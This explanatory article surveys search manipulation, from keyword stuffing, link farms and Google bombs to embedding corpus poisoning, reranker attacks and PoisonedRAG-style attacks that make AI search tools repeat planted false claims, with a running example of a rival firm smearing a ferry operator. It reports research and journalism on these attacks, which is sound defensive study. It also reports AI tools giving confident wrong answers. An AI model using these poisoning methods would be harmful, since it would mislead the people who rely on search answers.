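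Stuffing also makes the page longer, which lowers the scores of its other words. Suppose the average page has 500 words, b is 0.75, and someone adds a thousand copies of "ferry" to an average page. "Ferry" then scores 2.19, but any other word that appears once falls from 1.00 to 0.55. For a query that combines "ferry" with one of those words, equally rare, the stuffed page would score about 2.7, while a page of average length that used each word ten times would score about 3.9.

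Repeating a word raised a page's score more under the simpler formula that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe, which multiplies the word's share of the page's text by its rarity. Doubling that share doubles the score. They list several fields that spammers stuffed with keywords, including titles, web addresses and the hidden keyword tags meant to describe a page. Spammers abused the keyword tags so much that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them.

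BM25 also ignores word order, so scrambling a page's words doesn't change its score. Robertson and Zaragoza say that taking word position into account has improved accuracy surprisingly little, probably because people could judge the relevance of many documents even with the words scrambled. That argument is reasonable for ordinary pages, but spammers have exploited the disregard for word order by inserting search terms into copied articles or joining sentences from different sources.

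### Why rare names are easy to capture

Suppose an index holds 2 billion pages. "Ostwik" appears on four of them, three genuine pages and one planted by the bus company. "Ferry" appears on 2 million and "safe" on 200 million. With natural logarithms, the rarity weights are about 19.9, 6.9 and 2.2.

Suppose a traveller searches for "Ostwik ferry safe". If the planted page is of average length and uses each word once, it scores 29.0. A page that never mentions Ostwik cannot score more than 20.0, even if it repeats the other two words endlessly. Only three other pages could therefore outscore the planted page on keywords, and it would still appear among the top four results if all three did.

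The bus company benefits because its planted page competes with only three honest ones. The name's high rarity weight doesn't favour the planted page over the others, since they all contain the name. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina likewise note that pages stuffed with huge numbers of unrelated words work best for obscure queries. When only a couple of pages are relevant, even a spam page with poor scores can reach the top results.

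### How PageRank counts links

Authors control the words on their own pages, so search engines also look at links from other people's pages. The best-known method is PageRank, which gives each page a score:

PR(p) = c × Σ PR(q)/out(q) + (1 − c)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and out(q) is the number of links on q, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor c is usually 0.85.

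Another way to understand PageRank is to imagine a reader who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends on it. A page that nobody links to still gets 0.15/N from the random jumps, where N is the number of pages on the web, and this small amount makes link farms possible.

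### What a link farm adds

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise a target page's score. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) analyses a farm in which k pages each link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them.

Call the target's score t and the score of each farm page s. The target divides its score among k pages, so each farm page has

s = c × t/k + (1 − c)/N

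If L is what links from outside the farm contribute, the target has

t = L + c × k × s + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the expression for s gives

t = L + c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and solving for t gives

t = L/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c at 0.85 and 1,000 farm pages, the last term is about 460/N. That is 460 times the score each page would have if all pages scored equally, and about 3,000 times the score of a page with no incoming links.

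Outside links count about 3.6 times because the target passes its score to the farm pages, which pass it back. The score loses 15% in each direction, so about 72% returns from each round trip, and adding up all the round trips gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.85²). A target with no outgoing links would get only L from outside and about 128/N from the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, although several give an equal one.

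Each extra farm page adds only about 0.46/N to the target page's score, while a good outside link can add far more. Suppose a well-known page has a score of 10,000/N and 20 links, one of which points to the target. That link contributes 425/N, which the farm amplifies to about 1,530/N. The spammer would need more than 3,300 extra farm pages to get the same increase.

Spammers therefore try to collect outside links too. The methods in *Web Spam Taxonomy* include posting links in blog comments, getting listed in web directories, and buying lapsed domain names that other sites still link to. Some spammers copy useful material, such as software documentation, so that people will link to it, and hide links in it that point to the page they want to promote.

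Spammers can also connect their link farms. If two target pages, each with 1,000 farm pages, link only to each other instead of back to their own farm pages, both scores rise from 460/N to 851/N. This is because the targets no longer pass any of their score to farm pages, which nobody needs to find. In larger groups, though, some targets may score lower than they would alone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms of different sizes with their targets linked in a ring, and the largest farm's target would have scored higher on its own.

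In Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a practitioner objected that good link spammers no longer connected their own pages and instead collected links from as many pages as they could. He had not yet read the whole paper, which does cover outside links. But if he was right about common practice, the contribution from outside links, L, matters more than the size of the farm.

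How much these techniques change a ranking depends on how the search engine combines its scores. Robertson and Zaragoza suggest that adding the logarithm of PageRank to the keyword score may work well. With that rule, raising a page's PageRank from 0.15/N to 460/N adds about 8 points, and making the farm ten times larger adds only another 2.3. Google has not published its current formula, so we can't tell from these numbers how well a link farm would work there now.

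### Links that supply the words

A link also has anchor text, the words a reader clicks on. These words often describe the linked page well, so search engines count them as part of that page's text, even though somebody else wrote them.

Words in anchor text can also carry more weight than the page's own words. Robertson and Zaragoza give settings from a 2003 search contest in which a word in anchor text counted 35 times as much as one in the body, before saturation. With that test's k₁ of 27.5 and text of average length, one occurrence in anchor text scores about 16 times as much as one in the body.

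Pranksters made Google return a chosen page for an insulting phrase by using that phrase as the text of links to the page, a trick known as a Google bomb. In the most famous case, many people linked to President George W. Bush's page with the words "miserable failure". According to *how a search engine might fight googlebombing*, these links pushed his page to the top of the results for that phrase. *Click Here for Googlebombs* (2007) notes that the phrase never appeared on his site.

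The trick also worked in other languages. According to the 2007 news report *google fixes 'some' link bombs*, a Danish search for "primitive troll" led to an official page about Denmark's prime minister, and a French phrase meaning "insignificant sheep" led to a biography of Quebec's premier.

Few ordinary pages compete for such phrases, just as few compete for "Ostwik ferry". The bus company could use the same method without writing a false page. If enough sites linked to the ferry operator's home page with the words "unsafe ferry", that page could become a top result for that phrase.

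### Google's 2007 fix

Google initially left the results alone. In September 2005, Marissa Mayer, then a director of consumer web products at the company, said Google did not condone the practice but was reluctant to change results by hand, according to Infopackets' *Google Takes Action Against Googlebombs*. She argued that such pranks did not affect the overall quality of Google's search.

In January 2007, Moulton and Carattini announced on Google's blog, in *A quick word about Googlebombs* (2007), that improved analysis of the web's link structure had begun to reduce the effect of many Google bombs. Searches for the targeted phrases would now typically return articles and discussions about the prank instead. In the post, which Bryant (2007) quotes in *Googlebombs Away*, they wrote that these bombs had not been a high priority because they usually involved obscure phrases, but that more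 and more people had come to believe the results were Google's own opinion.

Google chose an algorithm over manual changes to deal with Google bombs, partly because an algorithm could work in many languages. Moulton and Carattini described its effect as very limited and did not claim that it handled every prank. There were fewer than a hundred well-known Google bombs, so the fix is weak evidence of how Google dealt with commercial link spam.

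Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bomb Defusing Has Two Algorithms* (2009) reports that Google ran the system manually, as often as it wanted, rather than continuously. A new Google bomb could therefore work until the next run. The article also summarises Google engineer Matt Cutts's explanation that one algorithm detected Google bombs and reduced their effect, while another searched the whole index for more.

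### Spreading trust from vetted sites

PageRank gives every page a small score to pass on, including each page in a link farm. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed giving this starting score only to sites that a person had checked. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spam often links to good pages.

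To choose the starting sites, they ranked all sites by how much of the web a reader could reach by following links from them. They took the top 25,000 and kept about 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory. They inspected 1,250 of these by hand and selected 178, each controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university, company or government body.

TrustRank uses the PageRank formula, except that the imaginary reader's random jumps always land on one of the 178 sites. Trust then spreads through links, becoming weaker at each step and dividing among all the links on a page. The term containing k disappears from the link-farm formula, so a thousand farm pages add nothing. But links from trusted parts of the web still count 3.6 times, so one misplaced link from a trusted site can help a spammer considerably.

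The researchers tested this on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had crawled by August 2003. They divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, each with 5% of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each group. They could classify 748 of the 1,000 sampled sites, and 135 of those 748 were spam.

Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. Grouping sites by TrustRank instead, with the same group sizes, left virtually no spam in the top five groups. Spam sites from the second-highest PageRank group dropped seven groups on average, while most reputable sites stayed about where they were.

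TrustRank worked less well as a filter for the whole index. Keeping only the top ten groups would have reduced the share of spam in the sample from 18% to 14%, but it would also have removed 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they received no trust unless they were among the 178 seed sites. A single researcher judged which sites were spam, though he had learned the method by watching experts.

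These limits matter most for little-known subjects. A small ferry operator that no established site links to would get no trust, so TrustRank could not place it above the planted page. The bus company may even get more trust than the ferry operator if a tourist office links to its timetable. TrustRank estimates whether a site tries to deceive search engines, so a normal company site with one false paragraph about a competitor might pass even a careful inspection.

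### Detecting link spam

Other methods look for link patterns typical of link farms. Software often creates large farms, so thousands of pages can have exactly the same number of incoming or outgoing links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that in one study, most pages with unusually common link counts were spam. They add that this method often misses the irregular farms that more sophisticated spammers use.

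Another way to detect link spam is to compare a group's total PageRank with the amount it receives from outside. Target pages that link heavily to each other can multiply what they receive by almost 1/(1 − c), or about 6.7 when the damping factor c is 0.85. However, blogs that often link to each other can produce the same pattern, so a high ratio is only a reason to look more closely.

Spam mass, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina developed with colleagues, measures the share of a page's PageRank that disappears when random jumps lead only to known good sites. If a page has a score of 500/N and 460/N of that comes from a link farm, its spam mass is 92%. On the AltaVista data, the method identified 25,000 sites, about 95% of which were targets of very large link farms. The method fails when a page gets most of its score from links outside the farm. The Search Engine Roundtable writer said good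 spammers worked this way.

*Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 paper that builds on TrustRank, states that no single method could detect every kind of spam. Researchers also had only rough estimates of how much spam there was. In manual checks collected in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, 8.1% of 751 pages from a crawl in 2002 and 2003 were spam, as were 6.9% of 535 pages from another crawl in 2002. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10% to 15% of the web was spam, partly because of the 18% found in the AltaVista sample. That sample deliberately included many high-ranking sites, so it probably doesn't represent the whole web.

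These figures are more than 20 years old, and they measure how much spam was in a crawl, not how much of it people saw in search results. They also count only pages built to mislead a ranking algorithm, so they probably leave out a page like the bus company's.

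## How do crafted passages deceive search by meaning?

Search tools that match by meaning compare the embeddings of queries and passages. An attacker can craft a passage whose embedding lies close to those of many different queries.

### How embedding search scores a passage

An embedding is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow with a direction and a length. The retriever's encoder, a neural network, computes a vector for each passage in advance. When a query arrives, the retriever scores the query's vector against each passage's vector.

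One common score is the dot product. For two vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), it is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The other common score is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If every vector has a length of 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product.

Real embeddings typically contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an encoder maps three questions about the Ostwik ferry to the vectors below, all of length 1. The collection contains a genuine timetable page at (1, 0) and the bus company's passage at (0.864, 0.504).

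| Question | Vector | Score of the timetable page | Score of the planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the ferry leave? | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| What does a ticket cost? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Is the ferry safe? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The timetable page ranks first for the first question, and the planted passage ranks first for the other two. If the ferry operator added a page about fares and another about safety, each with the same vector as the matching question, the planted passage would rank second for the first two questions and third for the last. A search tool that keeps five passages per question would still retrieve it for all three questions.

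The planted passage points in the same direction as the average of the three question vectors, (0.8, 0.467). A passage's average score across the questions equals its dot product with that average vector. For a passage of length 1, this score is highest when the passage points in that direction, and it then equals the length of the average vector, 0.93.

When the queries have less in common, their average vector is shorter. For two queries at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best average score one passage can get is 0.71. For queries spread evenly in all directions, it is zero. One passage can therefore cover a family of related questions, but not every question people might ask. To cover more, an attacker can sort the queries into groups and craft one passage for each group.

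### Why a long vector can win

Some retrievers use the dot product without scaling all vectors to the same length, so doubling the length of a passage's vector doubles its scores. Suppose the bus company's passage is at (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2 and points towards the safety question. It scores 1.2 on the timetable question, while the timetable page scores 1 despite matching that question perfectly. With cosine similarity, the planted passage would score 0.6 and rank below the timetable page.

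The measured effect can be large. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine retrievers, including Contriever, an older open model that uses the dot product. Passages with the target query simply copied in had an average similarity score of 1.41 with that query, while the optimised passages averaged 3.45. They found retrievers that use the dot product more vulnerable overall than those that use cosine similarity.

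### Finding the words

The attacker can calculate the ideal vector, but an encoder can't turn a vector back into text, so the attacker still has to search for words that produce that vector. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed how to do this for many queries at once and called the attack corpus poisoning. Most earlier attacks edited an existing passage to change its rank for one or a few queries.

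Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a copy of the retriever. Software can use the copy to calculate a gradient, which estimates how much the score would change if one token replaced another. The software tries the most promising replacements, keeps one that improves the score and repeats the process. Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps on 50-token passages. The results read unnaturally because the method optimises the vector without checking whether the text makes sense.

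An attacker without a copy of the search model can still change a passage's words by trial and error and keep the changes that raise its score. This requires a service that reveals scores, rankings or embeddings.

Zhong and colleagues tested their passages on questions they had not used to craft them. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The collection, Natural Questions, has 2.6 million passages.

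| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search queries | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 planted passages, or less than 0.02% of the collection, the rate reached at least 50% for every retriever. Contriever is clearly more vulnerable than the others, so results from Contriever alone probably exaggerate the danger to other retrievers.

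These passages were easier to craft because they didn't have to say anything in particular. When Zhong and colleagues required each passage to begin with a false claim about the government poisoning people, one passage reached Contriever's top 20 for 11.7% of questions, and a set of ten did so for 59.6%. An attacker who wants to spread a claim therefore needs more passages than one who only wants to disrupt the results.

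The passages also worked in collections they were not crafted for. Fifty passages crafted for Natural Questions reached the top 20 on Contriever for 94.1% of questions about finance, and the lowest rate among eight other collections was 69.6%. The passages did not work on other retrievers, because each encoder assigns its own vectors. Even passages crafted for one version of Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the other, and BM25, which matches exact words, never returned the planted passages in the top 20.

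### One subject or every subject

Ben-Tov and Sharif argued that most attackers would target one subject, such as a public figure. They also noticed a flaw in Zhong and colleagues' method, which optimises a list of tokens. A web page contains text, so an attacker would have to convert the list to text, which the retriever may then split into different tokens, making the passage less effective. Some of the success Zhong and colleagues reported would probably not have carried over to a real page.

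Ben-Tov and Sharif designed their attack to avoid this problem. Each passage began with the attacker's message, followed by up to 100 optimised tokens. They added these passages to MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries, and counted how often one of the added passages reached the top 10 results.

| Target | Planted passages | Queries with a planted passage in the top 10 |
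|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers, always in first place |
| Queries about one subject | 10 | Over 50% on average on six of the nine |
| Queries about any subject | 100 | 5% to 20% on most retrievers |

The success rates fall for broader targets, as expected from the geometry. In the middle row, Ben-Tov and Sharif crafted the passages from half of the queries about each of eight subjects and tested them on the other half. The ten passages, about 0.0001% of the collection, reached the top 100 for nearly all of the queries on every retriever, including the retrievers on which they often missed the top 10.

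To check whether a better attack could do much more, they also inserted vectors that pointed in exactly the ideal direction, without finding text to match them. In the one-subject setting, their real passages achieved most of the success of these vectors on every retriever.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) extended this to a commercial model in a smaller experiment, described in *TROPT*. They added ten passages to the same collection and tested them on 62 unseen queries about Harry Potter. A planted passage reached the top 10 for 72% to 76% of the queries, both with an open retriever and with an embedding model that OpenAI offers only as an online service. They had no access to the OpenAI model's parameters, so they relied on trial and error with the embeddings it returned. They tested only one subject, so the rate could be quite different for others.

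### Are newer retrievers harder to fool?

Many recent retrievers use large language models as encoders. Li and colleagues compared six of these with two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3. They used an improved version of Zhong and colleagues' method to craft 10 or 50 documents for each retriever, then tested these documents on unseen questions from three datasets. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of 50 planted documents reached the top 20 results.

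| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only 10 planted documents, the attack's success rate was 49% to 94% against Contriever and at most 16% against retrievers built from language models. These newer retrievers generally resisted the attack better than the older ones, but they varied a lot. For example, Linq did worse than several others on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article.

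Larger models may resist attacks better. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate against the Qwen3 family fell from 25.1% for the smallest version (600 million parameters) to 11.0% for the largest (8 billion). Li and colleagues could not explain why GTE resisted every attack, partly because its developers have not published how they trained it.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results are less reassuring. With their stronger attack on single subjects, the smallest Qwen3 retriever was about as vulnerable as the average of the older models they tested. Li and colleagues used shorter planted texts, mostly tested a larger version of Qwen3 and, most importantly, targeted questions on all subjects, which Ben-Tov and Sharif's figures show is much harder. The low rates in the table are therefore weak evidence that newer retrievers would resist an attack on one person or company. GTE's result also applies only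 to this particular attack.

### What an outsider can do

Li and colleagues also inserted the documents crafted for each retriever into the collections searched by the others. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair and dataset, even against Contriever, so an attacker gains almost nothing by optimising a passage for the wrong retriever.

Attackers can often find out or guess which retriever a tool uses. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that some search software uses open models, which anyone can download and attack on their own computer. One model they tested, MiniLM, had over 300 million downloads by February 2025. Commercial embedding services also let customers encode their own text, so an attacker can test passages before publishing them.

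If the retriever is secret, an attacker can train an imitation of it. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, assumed the attacker could see only the top ten documents for each query. They used each of those documents as a new query, which produced up to 100 more results, and trained a small retriever to reproduce the pattern of results. They then added text from relevant documents to the document they wanted to promote, and used the imitation to choose synonyms that would raise its rank.

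Wei and colleagues report that this method outperformed earlier attacks, especially for documents that had initially ranked low. Their imitation and their target were both built on BERT, an older type of language model, so the method might work less well on a retriever with a very different design. Li and colleagues chose not to test imitation, because a poor copy would make a retriever look safer than it is. Their transfer rates of below 1% therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the target.

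In these experiments, the results also depend only on the retriever's score. A web search engine uses many other signals, and a gibberish passage on an unknown site might never get into its index. The experiments more closely resemble a company or an AI tool searching its own collection of documents.

### Fooling a reranker with fluent text

Many systems use a reranker to rescore the passages that the retriever picks. The retriever encodes the query and each passage separately, whereas the reranker processes them together and can compare their words directly. The reranker's scores are more accurate but take more computation, so developers run it only on the retriever's results.

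Crafted passages can fool rerankers too. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes how these attacks developed. Early ones replaced words in a document with synonyms or inserted short strings of words. The inserted strings could move a document far up the ranking, but readers and filters could often detect them. Later attacks added whole sentences linking the document to the query, or used a language model to rewrite large parts of it.

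Heavy rewriting can change the document's message. The bus company gains little if its rewritten page ranks first but no longer includes the claim that the ferry failed its inspection.

Bigdeli and colleagues trained a language model to write a fluent sentence that raises a given document's rank. To produce training examples, they had a model write candidate sentences, inserted them into documents and recorded how the ranker's ordering changed. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and then trained it further to prefer sentences that raised a document's rank more. It could then write new sentences without querying the ranker.

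They report that the method moved a large share of the documents into the top 10 and top 50 and outperformed earlier attacks on three standard tests. It also worked on several kinds of ranker, including ones built from language models, whereas the optimised gibberish failed on any retriever it was not crafted for. This is probably because rankers have all learned to favour text that seems to address the query, while each gibberish passage exploits the peculiarities of one encoder.

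The researchers still needed access to a ranker while collecting examples. They tested the attack on research collections, so the results don't show how well it would work on a commercial search engine.

### When chunking and reranking stop the attack

Before indexing a document, many tools cut it into short pieces called chunks. The retriever returns chunks, and a reranker sorts them before they reach the language model. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that together these steps stop most existing attacks.

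Researchers tested three published attacks (PoisonedRAG, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG) on three collections of questions with six language models. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, so the success rates also depend on how each model used the text it received. The table gives the range of rates across collections and models.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
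|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Nie and colleagues' adapted attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Chunking weakens an attack by separating words that produce a high score only when they are together. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's score its best chunk kept. With chunks of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, a typical document from the three older attacks kept 30% to 34%. With chunks of 512 characters, the figure was about 39 percentage points higher. Chunk size can therefore make a large difference, although developers normally choose it for other reasons.

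Reranking removes many of the remaining pieces. A reranker gives higher scores to coherent passages that answer the question directly, and a fragment of an optimised document is often neither coherent nor a direct answer.

The adapted attack starts from a fluent passage that gives the attacker's answer, then adjusts the wording to score well with the retriever and the reranker at several chunk sizes. Each part of the text is meant to work by itself, so where the tool cuts the text matters less.

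Very small chunks still reduced the attack's success. With 128-character chunks, it succeeded about 80% to 86% of the time under ordinary chunking and about 70% to 77% under late chunking. In late chunking, the encoder processes the whole document before the tool divides it, so the surrounding text influences each chunk's embedding and dilutes the effect of the planted words.

The adapted attack's high success rates warrant caution because the attacker knew the target questions and, in the main tests, had models of the same type as the retriever and reranker. The paper's text and table also give different figures for how much some parts of the attack contribute. The drop in the older attacks' success is easier to believe because the same pattern appears in every collection and with every language model tested.

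These obstacles would do little to stop a simple false statement. "The Ostwik ferry failed its last safety inspection" is about 50 characters long, fits into one chunk and answers the safety question directly. A reranker would probably score it highly for the same reasons it would a true answer.

Whether the statement reaches the reranker depends on which other pages compete with it. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, the attacker's message alone never reached the top 10 for an unrelated query in a collection of 8.8 million passages. The bus company's claim has an advantage because it is about the ferry, which only three honest pages mention. However, Zhong and colleagues note that embedding retrievers can struggle with rarely mentioned names. A retriever that barely distinguishes Ostwik from other places might return pages about other ferries, and travellers might then find neither the false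 claim nor the correct one.

### Language models as relevance judges

Developers measure how well a search system works by checking whether its results are relevant to a set of test queries. People used to judge relevance, but developers increasingly ask a language model to label each pair of query and document. If planted text can fool that model too, the developers' measurements will be wrong as well as the search results.

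Li and colleagues cite Tamber and Lin's finding that content injected into a document can mislead models that judge relevance. In a simple version, an old trick called keyword stuffing, the attacker pastes the words of the query into an irrelevant text, which can be enough for the model to label it "relevant". The label should depend on whether the text helps to answer the query, but even a model that is supposed to understand the text can give too much weight to shared words.

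The same trick works on many retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a passage containing a toxic statement unrelated to the query, and it never reached the top 10 results. When they copied the query into the passage, it reached the top 10 for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. The trick did not work well against the range of queries about a whole subject, except on Contriever, because copying one query does little to match differently worded ones.

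Retrievers and judges are different systems, so these percentages don't measure how often a judge would be fooled. Bigdeli and colleagues' results are more relevant to judges, because some of the rankers they misled were language models comparing documents with a query, which is much the same task as judging relevance. Their inserted sentences were also fluent, so a check for pasted keywords might not catch them.

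A judge's error matters most when it comes from a weakness shared with the search system being evaluated. Suppose the bus company's page repeats travellers' questions without answering them. A reranker built from a language model might place the page first, and a judge built from a similar model might label it relevant. The developer would then take the planted page's top ranking as a sign that the search was working well. A sample of results labelled by people could reveal the problem, but only if it included a query about the Ostwik ferry.

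## What do AI search tools do with planted pages?

A planted page can change an AI search tool's answer only if the tool retrieves the page and the language model then relies on the page's claim. Both steps are much more likely when nobody else has written about the subject.

### Retrieval and adoption

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) set out these two conditions and presented an attack designed to meet both. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants several texts, each with two parts. One part is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model given only this passage produces that answer. The other part gets the text retrieved. An attacker who can't inspect the retriever uses the question itself for this part, because few texts would match the question more closely.

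In a test of this attack on the Natural Questions collection, five planted texts for each target question, mixed in with millions of genuine texts, made the system give the false answer 97% of the time. Five other attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

The system passed five texts to the model for each question, so planted texts could fill all five places. When all five agree, the model has little basis for any other answer, so the 97% is little guide to what happens when a genuine page is among them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks, so an attack doesn't always need a majority of the texts.

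Both studies used research collections. Nie and colleagues' tests suggest that a tool that also uses chunking and reranking may be much harder to mislead this way.

The two conditions combine by multiplication:

P(answer repeats the claim) = P(page retrieved) × P(claim adopted, given retrieval)

If a tool retrieves the bus company's page for 60% of questions about the Ostwik ferry, and the model accepts the page's claim in half of those cases, then 30% of the answers will describe the ferry as unsafe. This calculation assumes that the model never gets the claim from another source.

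### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few or no reliable pages exist. Data voids help attackers because the planted page has few competitors for retrieval and nothing else in the model's input contradicts it.

Some data voids form around things that don't exist. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) reports that Lily Ray, a search specialist, asked the AI search tool Perplexity for recent news about her field. The answer included a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking in September 2025, which had never happened. Both citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Nobody reports that an update did not take place, so at first the only pages about it were false.

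Ray thinks such errors spread as automated sites copy each other, until a tool finds several pages that seem to agree. Her theory fits the case, although she did not trace the copying. This process wouldn't require an attacker, but it could also spread a planted claim.

### How a written answer hides thin evidence

Traditional search results give readers some indication of how weak the evidence is. Someone who searches for the ferry's safety record can see that only one relevant page comes up and that a rival published it. An AI tool may turn the same page into a fluent paragraph that reads just like an answer based on twenty independent sources.

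Citations in AI search answers help readers less than they should. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited source. An unsupported claim can still be true, but a reader can't confirm it by following the link. A planted page creates the opposite problem, because it may support the claim even though both are false.

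In a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test on news articles, eight AI search tools were also generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately, Columbia Journalism Review reported. They gave wrong or speculative answers instead, and the paid versions gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones.

### Hot dogs, a disease and a paperweight

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, published in early 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain described the best-known demonstration, which took him about 20 minutes. He posted an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and cited the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating his claims, but Anthropic's Claude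 was not.

Gemini gave no source. The other tools that repeated the claim linked to the article, but they rarely mentioned that it was the only source on the subject.

Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website gets little traffic, so the page did not need a large audience. It also had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. The test shows that one page can be enough in a data void, but one article on a joke subject can't show how often this works.

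AI tools can repeat planted claims even when they are implausible. Dagens' *Scientists invented fake disease—and AI told users it was real* summarises a report in *Nature* about Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher who invented a condition called "bixonimania". In 2024, her team published fake papers about it that thanked Starfleet Academy and stated in places that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and others supplied symptoms and prevalence rates.

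Dagens attributes this to the datasets that AI systems absorb. Live search seems a more likely explanation for the early answers, because a few weeks is very little time for a developer to collect text, train a model and release it. The same system sometimes called the disease real and sometimes fake, depending on how the question was worded. Some researchers later cited the fake condition in peer-reviewed work, and one journal article was retracted.

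The level of detail may also affect which claim an AI tool repeats. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three false stories about it. Almost every AI tool he tried used the false information, and he concluded that the tools use the most detailed story. This is plausible, but he tested only one invented company. He also works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software and benefits from his advice that companies publish a clear official account of themselves.

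### A made-up concept on ten live tools

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a much larger test on live tools. They used only ordinary accounts on public websites.

The researchers first put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026 to find out which websites the tools already cited, and collected 17,211 citations. Twenty sites accounted for 70.8% of the citations by Wenxin, a Chinese assistant from Baidu, while the figure for DeepSeek was 20.5%. Six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users.

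In April, the researchers posted 27 articles, with one on each of three topics at each of nine such sites. The topics were a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained invented names, phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They had checked beforehand that the tools did not already produce these details. They asked each tool five questions about each topic every day for a week.

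| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a tool first cited a post, and they leave out tools that never did. Over the whole week and all ten tools, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% contained a planted detail. Assuming each topic had a third of the answers, about 39% of those on the concept cited a post, compared with 9% on the keyboard and 5% on the opinion question.

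AI search tools can link to a planted page without repeating its claims. After its first citation, Perplexity linked to a post about the made-up concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, repeated one in 23 of 35 answers. Google's tool linked to a post in 15 of 33 answers and repeated a detail in two. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* notes that the paper doesn't identify the Google product.

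### Where the posts failed

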